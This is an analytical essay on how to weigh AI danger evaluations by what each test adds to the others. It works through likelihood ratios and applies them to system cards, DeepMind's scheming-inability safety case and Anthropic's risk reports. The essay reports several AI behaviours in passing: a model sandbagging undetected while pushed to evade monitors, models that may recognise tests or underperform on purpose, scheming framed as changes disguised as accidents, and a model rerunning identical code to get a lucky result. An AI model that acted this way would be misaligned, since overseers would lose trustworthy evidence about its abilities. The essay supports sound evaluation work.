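# Choosing AI danger evaluations by what each adds to the others

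## What a danger evaluation shows, and why counting tests can mislead

A danger evaluation is a test that gives evidence about whether an AI model could or would cause serious harm. Some measure whether a model can break into computer systems or help a novice make a known pathogen. Others look at how the model behaves when it could deceive the people overseeing it. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside organisations run some too. Developers publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. The results also inform decisions about whether to release the model, who can use it and what safeguards to apply.

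Developers usually base such a judgment on a suite, meaning a set of evaluations whose results they consider together, and suites have grown long. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the biological capabilities alone take up pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's card for its GPT-6.2 models. Whether many reassuring results amount to strong evidence depends on how much each result adds to the others, and counting the tests cannot show that.

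### The kinds of test, and who runs them

Question sets are the simplest kind of evaluation. The model answers a fixed list of questions and a program marks the answers. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, which is a multiple-choice exam with images.

Agent tasks give the model tools, a time limit and a piece of work to finish. In one task from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model receives RNA sequences, each scored on an unnamed property. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which grades the results, has given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, so the model's results can be compared with theirs.

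In red-teaming, people act as attackers, try to get harmful help from the model, and rate what they get. Anthropic's expert red-teamers use a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). Human studies measure what people achieve with the model's help. They are usually uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a harmful task.

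In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how developers use such tests to make decisions. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer acts, for instance by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk. The action can be substantial. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI responded by encrypting the model files, monitoring everything the model does with tools, and requiring a model to pass a set of alignment tests before staff can use it.

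Most of this testing happens inside the companies. Outsiders get a narrower window, though they can still change the outcome. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access on October 26, sent its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Along the way it noticed that an early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests from a test about evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every one. (Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

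### Seven evaluations behind one set of judgments

Evaluators test a danger hypothesis, which is a specific claim about the model, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. Anthropic has two such hypotheses for chemical and biological weapons. One is that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The other is that it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

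Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, names seven evaluations behind these judgments.

| Evaluation | Kind | Weapons it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and non-expert red-teaming | Red-teaming | Known and novel |
| Tabletop exercise pairing biologists with language-model specialists | Human study | Known and novel |
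| Long-form virology tasks | Agent task | Known |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Question set | Known |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Agent task | Known |
| RNA sequence prediction and design | Agent task | Novel |
| Viral capsid prediction | Agent task | Novel |

The results were mixed. On the two long-form virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, where human experts averaged 0.221. It met all the criteria of the DNA screening test for only one of ten pathogens. The biology red-teamers gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4. In the tabletop exercise, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists when both had the model's help. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of replacing rare experts but may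 well have the capability for known weapons, and it treats the model as if it does.

No formula turns seven results into those two conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next version, described the process this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz agreed with the biological verdict and thinks most such decisions come out well, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

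OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations under one heading, and three of them concern laboratory protocols or troubleshooting. Those three could be separate pieces of evidence or something closer to one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each danger threshold from "additional informational assessments", so it does not treat every test as equal, but this separation does not show how much the tests within each group overlap.

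### Flags and clear results

We can simplify the results of a danger evaluation to two. A flag means the test found a sign of danger, and a clear result means it found none.

If a model writes a working exploit during an evaluation, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because someone with better tools or more patience may get the same model to succeed. Their example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. After a team working on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

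A result that finds no danger assumes that the evaluators thought of the relevant threats, that failure at the proxy task implies failure at the real one, and that the evaluators got the model to do its best work. The last is hard to achieve. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will do badly on a test made of them, so Anthropic runs many of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version without that training. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model sandbagged without being detected. Six days after publishing the model's card, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

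A flag shows that the model can do the test's task, but linking that to serious harm takes a separate argument. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its DNA screening test, whose automatic grader may pass designs that would never yield a working virus and may reject some approaches that would. The company plans to drop the test for that reason. A test can therefore flag a safe model as well as clear a dangerous one.

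### What one clear result is worth

A clear result is still evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no information about whether the model is dangerous. The further the ratio is below 1, the stronger the evidence that the model is safe.

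Take an invented test A, which gives a clear result for 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a clear result is 0.30 / 0.90, or 1/3. Suppose that evaluators start out giving the danger hypothesis a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the starting odds of 1/9 by 1/3 gives 1/27. Odds of 1 to 27 are one chance in 28, or 3.6%. A flag would instead have multiplied the starting odds by 0.70 / 0.10 = 7, raising the probability to about 44%.

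All the worries about weak testing concern that 30%, the share of dangerous models that come out clear. If evaluators tested well enough to miss only 3% of dangerous models, the ratio would be 1/30 and a clear result would bring the probability down to about 0.4%. If they tested so poorly that they missed 90%, the ratio would be 1 and they would learn nothing from a clear result. Barnett and Thiergart think that clear results could in principle support a judgment about misuse if the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, but they doubt that current evaluations meet that condition.

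### Adding a near-copy

Now the evaluators add test B, which on its own is exactly as accurate as A and also gives a clear result. Multiplying the odds by 1/3 again would give 1 to 81, or 1.2%, but this could overstate what B adds to A.

That second multiplication is valid only if the test results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is dangerous, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. A and B would then miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons.

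But suppose B is nearly a copy of A, say, because it uses the same style of question, or because the same people ran it with the same tools on the same version of the model. B will then usually miss the dangerous models that A missed. Say that after a clear result on A, B is clear for 90% of dangerous models and 97% of safe ones. The evaluators now need the conditional likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood ratio given the results they already have. It is 0.90 / 0.97, or about 0.93. Multiplying the odds of 1/27 by 0.93 gives odds of about 0.034, which is a probability of 3.3%.

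The arithmetic is easier to see with a crowd of 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are dangerous.

| Models remaining | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Clear on A | 300 | 8,100 | 3.6% |
| Clear on A and B, if B were independent | 90 | 7,290 | 1.2% |
| Clear on A and B, with B a near-copy | 270 | 7,857 | 3.3% |

An independent B would catch 210 of the 300 dangerous models that A missed. The near-copy catches only 30, because it misses most of the same models as A. B's accuracy would not reveal this overlap, since B alone is as good as A.

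The error grows quickly as the list gets longer. Multiplying together ten clear results, each with a ratio of 1/3, would put the probability of danger at about one in 530,000. If nine of the ten were near-copies, and each shifted the odds by as much as B did, the correct probability would be 1.9%.

After a clear A, then, B is a redundant evaluation: its result is nearly predictable whether or not the model is dangerous. Its incremental diagnostic value, meaning how much evaluators should expect it to improve their judgment given the tests they have already run, is small. About 97 times in 100 it comes back clear and nudges the estimate from 3.6% to 3.3%. The rest of the time it gives a flag, and the estimate goes back up to 11%. (These percentages are exact because they are invented; a real test, run a limited number of times, adds sampling error. And what a given shift is worth depends on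 the cost of a wrong decision.)

The same B is more useful when A has flagged a model than when A has cleared it. Of the 1,600 models that A flags, 700 are dangerous and 900 are safe. At the rates above, B gives a clear result for 273 of them, 30 dangerous and 243 safe, so a clear result from B lowers the estimated chance that a flagged model is dangerous from 44% to 11%. A near-copy of A can therefore be nearly useless for catching the dangerous models A missed and still be a decent check on the models A flags. Whether a test is redundant depends on which results the evaluators already have.

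Developers sometimes reason this way without doing the arithmetic. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic skipped red-teaming and uplift trials because the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Its stated policy allows it to omit such resource-intensive work when the results are unlikely to change the assessment. It instead ran five automated biological evaluations, on which Opus 5 did about as well as, or slightly better than, the stronger Claude Mythos 5.

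A different kind of test then gave contrary evidence. Anthropic had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign on its own, with the goal of producing 30 designs that would bind one protein but not a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on avoiding the related protein, and the other run delivered nothing. Partly on this evidence, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be less capable than Mythos 5 and below the threshold for novel weapons.

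The campaign had three runs in all, with an early snapshot of Opus 5, and since the finding favoured the less alarming conclusion, a sceptic could fairly ask for more evidence. Still, it seems right that the finding counted for a lot, because the campaign measured whether a model can carry a long project through to the end, which the five automated tests mostly left out. Those tests were all short, well-defined tasks, and a sixth of the same kind would probably have given a similar result.

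### Why people count tests anyway

The simplest reason to run many tests is that a model can be dangerous in several ways, and each danger hypothesis needs its own evidence. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons for Opus 5, relying instead on monitoring and on filters that block the most serious requests. More virology results could not have filled that gap. When tests cover separate threats, a longer list does mean that evaluators have checked more.

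Tests can also give wrong scores because of mistakes in how they are run. On September 22, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. HealthBench is not a danger evaluation, but the same thing could happen to one. A developer with only one test would have no warning of the error, while a second test that gave a conflicting result would at least be a reason to check. For this purpose, the second test can be very similar to the first, as long as it does not have the same fault.

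A record that outsiders can check is also valuable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence, using a wide range of methods, and to publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own view and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. An expert's private verdict that the tests were varied enough would allow neither. A published list of tests is at least a start, but to judge overlap, readers would also need to know how evaluators ran each test and which cases each one missed. That level of detail is hard to get even from people who favour openness. METR's report on a recent OpenAI incident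 included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or the code.

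## Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tests, which reviewers counted as about three

Google DeepMind has published more detail than most developers about one of its test suites. In May 2025 it released a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, along with the tests behind it, so outsiders could check the reasoning. A team of six did so in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), and counted one set of eleven awareness tests as about three.

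A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. A developer might claim that a model can't do some harmful thing and offer its failure on a set of tests as evidence. The argument has to explain why a model that fails those tests lacks the ability. Developers can easily leave this argument out, and the reviewers found that DeepMind had often linked its evidence directly to its claims without one.

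### What DeepMind argued

Scheming means that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skill to do severe harm by scheming, even if its goals were wrong. It didn't try to prove that the model had the right goals, which would be much harder.

Two skills matter here. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and to use them. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. (Google gives both definitions in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).) The reasoning then runs:

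1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

For the first step, DeepMind cited earlier research and its own analysis of how a model could sabotage code, research and people's decisions. It set the threshold for stealth by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as good as the best humans at hiding what it does. For the second step, DeepMind used sixteen tests, eleven of awareness and five of stealth.

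Because the second step says "or", the stealth tests could still support the conclusion if the awareness tests turned out to be misleading. They are a weaker backup if the same fault could spoil both sets. A model that underperformed on purpose could do so on all sixteen tests, and Barrett and colleagues raise this doubt about both sets. They also reject the "or" itself, because a model with no awareness of its own could find what it needs in its prompt, and a model with no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both skills, and under that requirement neither set of tests could make up for faults in the other.

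### The tests and the scores

In the awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a computer and often meets an obstacle that it must detect without being told. In one test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the task requires more. The model can finish only if it detects the limit and changes its own settings.

The stealth tests give the model a devious objective and check whether it can succeed without arousing suspicion. In one, the model plays a customer support agent that could work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it.

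Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on awareness. Over 50 trials it had no successes at all on eight of the eleven tests. On stealth it did somewhat better, with low rates of success on three of the five. Google later ran the tests on the next model and gave the results in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025): three of eleven awareness tests solved, and one of four stealth tests. (The number of stealth tests is five in one passage of that report and four in others.)

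### Counting the awareness tests

The six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. Its users search an argument for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a step, and accept the argument only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers read the paper separately before comparing notes, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

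The reviewers counted the awareness tests by what each one requires of the model. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't complete its task without changing a configuration file, which contains settings that control how a program runs. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and the other getting information from logs. If the nine count as one test of one ability, the total is about three.

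The reviewers arrived at about three by reading the tests and grouping them, whereas the formula for an effective number of tests uses scores. Reading the tests can show that nine of them require the same thing, but not how often a model that fails one will fail the others.

DeepMind's results suggest that the nine configuration tests are not exact copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success on three of the eleven tests and none on the other eight. Only two tests fall outside the configuration group, so the model must have had some success on at least one test in the group and none on at least six. Success on one test didn't predict success on most of the others. But nine tests of one ability at different levels of difficulty would produce the same pattern. Such a range helps measure how well a model spots an obstructive setting, but it doesn't reveal much about other kinds of awareness.

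In another way, three may be too high a count. The tests mostly put the model on a Linux system with access to configuration files, and most last for a single session. A model that used the tools badly or gave up too soon could fail tests in all three groups even if it was aware of its situation. DeepMind's account of situational awareness is also broader than the suite. It includes knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to get something done, and seeking out new information. The reviewers found no argument that the eleven tests cover all of this.

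### The stealth tests, and the verdicts

The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One requires the model to cover up its own actions from start to finish, and the other requires it to get prohibited content past an automatic monitor. A model as stealthy as a top human should do much better on both than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so Gemini's poor results are some evidence for the claim.

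The customer support test is less informative, because a model that plans badly would also score poorly on it. The remaining two tests count weakly against DeepMind. In one, current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers see this as a real route to sabotage, but think the test measures persuasion more than stealth.

For each claim in the case, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses the same comparison as a number, but they used a five-step verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

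| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The narrow claims about performance on these tasks had moderate support, while the broad claims that the safety case needs had weak support. For awareness, the problem starts in the top row. A tenth configuration test would add evidence that the model does badly on tests of this kind, a claim that already has moderate support. It would add almost no evidence that such tests measure the ability that matters, and the conclusion depends on both claims.

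### What DeepMind had already conceded

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and mark ten as doubts DeepMind had raised itself. DeepMind had warned that both sets of tests might be too hard or too specific, and that it was unclear whether the stealth results would carry over to sabotage of code or research. It had also said that the model might have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, and that better supporting software might later help it perform better. It said to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

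Other caveats concern the comparison with employees. An AI agent can act faster than people can review its actions, and may get more opportunities to do harm. It might have a narrow superhuman skill, such as coding, that lets it do damage without much stealth. A company may also oversee its models less closely than its staff because close oversight costs money. DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future and to cover immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the size of these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

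Some of the reviewers' criticism may be harsh for a research paper. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, while admitting they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Six months after the paper, Google still called the approach exploratory and had given it no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. This is a fair defence against the complaint that DeepMind supplied no formal hazard log, but the tests overlap whatever the paper was for.

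Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version dated April 17, has since given the two skills a more formal role by setting a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from using the model inside the company. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) include, in the chapter on loss of control, an assessment against a tracked level. A test suite that missed some forms of awareness could therefore delay safeguards as well as weaken an argument in a paper.

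### Judging a new test by the explanation it would rule out

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the awareness tests. The simplest explanation is that it lacked the awareness, but the reviewers' list of gaps includes several others that also fit, and each suggests a test.

| Rival explanation of the failures | Test that could count against it |
|---|---|
| In real use, the model would learn about its situation from prompts and retrieved documents | Supply realistic material of this kind and see whether the model uses it |
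| Awareness builds up over many sessions, through stored memory | Give the model a lasting memory and test it across sessions |
| The model is aware, but poor with tools or quick to give up | Tell it outright which setting to change and see whether it can |
| The model is aware but holds back | Use methods that draw out hidden abilities, or examine the model's internal workings |

The reviewers recommend tests for the first two and point to the methods in the last row. The third is an ordinary control condition, which follows from their worry that the suite confuses awareness with skill at using tools. It takes little effort to run and is not a danger evaluation. If the model could change the setting when told to, its earlier failures would be better evidence about awareness. The control would therefore make the existing nine tests more informative, which a tenth test of the same kind would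 not do.

A hypothetical example shows why testing for a missed danger adds more than repeating a test. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails any awareness test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model builds up awareness only through memory. On a single-session configuration test, the dangerous model also fails 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and evaluators learn nothing from it. On a test that runs across sessions, the dangerous model might fail only 40% of the time. The ratio would then be 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, so a failure would be evidence of safety. A pass would suggest that DeepMind's conclusion does not hold for a model with memory.

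To add much to the existing tests, a new test has to differ in what could make it go wrong, not just in what it asks. Asking the model to notice a new kind of setting, in the same session and on the same sort of machine, would leave every row of the table unresolved. So would testing a fuller version of the agent that still had no memory. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro some supporting software that had it reason step by step and reflect on its work, but this was meant to draw out the model's ability in the tests and doesn't reproduce months of use inside a company.

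Awareness tests cannot resolve some doubts, including whether severe harm requires top human-level stealth. If it doesn't, a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous. The reviewers cite two cases in which one accepted change did enormous damage without any hiding. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

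These were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns scheming. Knight Capital's loss was also below $1 billion, the threshold for severe harm that the reviewers chose because they found no definition in DeepMind's paper. But a scheming model could make a change that looks like an accident, and it might need far less than top human-level stealth to get that change past a busy reviewer. So the CrowdStrike case casts doubt on DeepMind's first step, and better evidence about oversight would do more to resolve that doubt than further tests of the model.

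### Can anyone supply the likelihoods?

The main objection to reasoning this way comes from the same review. Two of the six reviewers weighed the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". The team published no point estimates in the main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and more precise arithmetic would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results would carry over to deployment.

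This seems right as an objection to calculating the probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. Evaluators would need to know how often a dangerous model fails the ninth configuration test after failing the other eight, and nobody has a collection of dangerous models to test. Two competent people could give very different answers, with no record to show who was closer. Google similarly concedes in its framework that it expects its own assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

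But the reviewers reached the most useful finding about the awareness suite without such numbers, by reading the eleven task descriptions and seeing that nine of the tasks required the same thing. Ranking the next tests needs only rough estimates. In the invented example, replacing the 40% with 20% gives a ratio of 0.21, and replacing it with 70% gives 0.74. People who chose these different figures would disagree about how much a failure on the cross-session test should count, but they would all run it before another configuration test, whose ratio stays at 1.

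Disputes about validity can also be expressed as likelihood ratios. Critics who say that a configuration test doesn't really measure awareness are saying that an aware model might well fail it, which means that the likelihood ratio of a failure is close to 1. This turns a general complaint about validity into a question that a particular test could help answer, though it doesn't settle who is right.

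Rough comparisons can't settle every choice. Choosing between a test with memory and a test with realistic prompts would mean judging which rival explanation is more likely and what each test would cost, which makes the choice subjective again. More measurement won't necessarily help if it measures something else. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, complains that in safety cases about scheming the sufficiency of the evidence is "asserted rather than measured", and proposes scoring whether a test's records are complete enough to reconstruct the decisions that a safety claim depends on. This would be useful for an auditor, but eleven well-recorded tests of a single ability could all score highly.

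Google has already judged overlap among its cybersecurity evaluations. In a footnote to the Gemini 3 Pro report, it explains that it retired all of them except its main benchmark because the others "add little signal" on top of it, but the footnote includes no calculation. Google also added a harder set of challenges that simulate attacks from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set, enough to trigger Google's early warning, but it completed none of the 13 new ones. Google cited that result in concluding that the model was still below the critical level.

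## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: saturated tests and tests the model may recognise

Google could replace its saturated cybersecurity challenges with harder ones. Anthropic has found it more difficult to do the same for tests of automated research, meaning a model's ability to take over the work of human researchers. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophe from this ability as "very low".

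The report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it runs only internally, and assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk. Automated research is one of them because a model that greatly sped up a technical field could upset the balance of power between countries, or cause more harm if it had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic is particularly interested in AI research because faster progress there could create further risks. The company looked mainly at Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and judged it far from able to fully automate research in key fields.

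### When every model passes

Anthropic used to base much of this judgment on a set of research tasks, such as making low-level code run faster, speeding up the training of a language model, or writing a compiler. It used these as rule-out tests, because a model that failed probably lacked skills it would need to accelerate research. A pass was only weak evidence that a model could do so.

By spring, models were passing almost every test. Anthropic's April system card covers Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected partners. Anthropic reports that the model made code run 399 times faster on the hard version of the first task, where a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human work. On language-model training, its average speedup was 52-fold, and anything above 4-fold corresponds to four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that the suite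 "no longer provides evidence" that a model falls short of the dangerous level. Evaluators call such tests saturated because current models all score near the top, so the tests no longer separate them.

To see how saturation weakens the evidence, suppose a dangerous model passes a research task 99% of the time. When models were weaker, a safe one passed 40% of the time, so a failure had a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.60, or 1/60, which is very strong evidence of safety. Now suppose safe models have improved and pass 98% of the time. Failures are now rare, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.98, or about 1.01. Evaluators who started with a 10% chance of danger would raise it to only about 11% after passes on ten such tests, even if the tests err for unrelated reasons.

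Nine of DeepMind's awareness tests required the same thing, which is a different problem from saturation. Evaluators learn almost nothing from a saturated test even when it is used alone, and making the tests more varied doesn't help unless some are also harder.

Saturated tests can still rank models if their scores have no ceiling, so Anthropic continues to report those scores for comparison, although it no longer uses them in its decision. It also combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index of ability, using a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before. It estimated the recent pace at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on where it split the record between the two periods.

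Outside testers have had the same problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

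Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it based the February finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's supporting software. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explained why the answers could not support a finding of very low risk.

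The lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 45% and at one in a thousand would tick the same box, so even if everyone ticked it, the risk could still be large. The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance, because it put the key question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months and told staff that their replies would help rule the next danger level in or out.

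Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the participants who gave reassuring answers. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

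METR also doubts that people make this kind of judgment well. Running randomised trials of how AI tools affect programmers' productivity left it sceptical of what people say in surveys about AI's effect on their work.

It classed the small sample as a minor issue, and the coarse answer options and poor calibration as significant ones. This ranking seems right, because surveying another fifty colleagues would have reduced the effect of chance in who replied, but they would have read the same heading and chosen from the same options. Adding one option, such as METR's suggested "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", would probably have been more informative.

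The argument had another gap, which no survey answer could have fixed. Anthropic asked whether the model could fully automate research, but a model could speed up AI progress enormously without doing that, for example by writing all the code and running every experiment while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The unpublished material that Anthropic shared helped but was not enough. METR's own evaluations of Opus 4.6 made the difference, together with months of public use without a credible report that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. The public record can also mislead, because a team that had automated its research might not disclose it. But that has nothing to do with how a survey is worded, so the survey and the public record are unlikely to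 be wrong for the same reason. However, a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of public use to consult.

When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It based its decision mainly on daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing researchers. In one case, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

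Anthropic admits that it struggles to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment, because models do very well on any task that is defined clearly enough, and is easy enough to check, to serve as a formal test. A harder set of similar tasks may only postpone this difficulty. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

By August the judgement was less clear-cut. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This time METR had much better access, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data.

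In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were also quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. Data on how much AI speeds up a company's work has no top score, so it can't saturate, but outsiders mostly have to take METR's word for what it shows.

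### More experts, or another kind of test

Judgments about chemical and biological weapons also depend on a few people. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon relied heavily on red-teaming. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed with the finding but thought it depended far too much on so few experts. Fewer than ten may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

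The reviewers also had doubts about the RNA task, one of the automated tests. People could spend up to two or three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so a higher limit might have raised its score. They wanted Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changes with it, or justify it. They also found that Anthropic had added no automated test for novel weapons since May 28, and had disclosed no outside check of this finding before release, although it had arranged one for autonomy.

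They recommended both more experts and new automated tests. Which would help more depends on why the existing experts might be wrong. In another invented case, experts always clear safe models, but there is a 20% chance that every expert misses a dangerous model because of something about the sessions, such as being too short for the model to show its best work. In the other 80% of cases, each expert independently has a 50% chance of missing it.

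Three experts would then all clear a dangerous model 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³). Five experts would all clear it 22.5% of the time and ten about 20%, and adding more experts could not bring the rate below 20%. Adding a long research project to the original three experts would lower the rate from 30% to 12% if the project missed 40% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons.

A fourth and fifth expert are therefore well worth adding where there are only three, as with chemical weapons, but a tenth adds little. The new kind of test adds even more, provided that evaluators give the model enough resources to do its best. If a tight budget made the project miss 80% of dangerous models, adding it would lower the combined miss rate only to 24%, and two more experts would have been the better choice.

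### One suspicion behind many clear results

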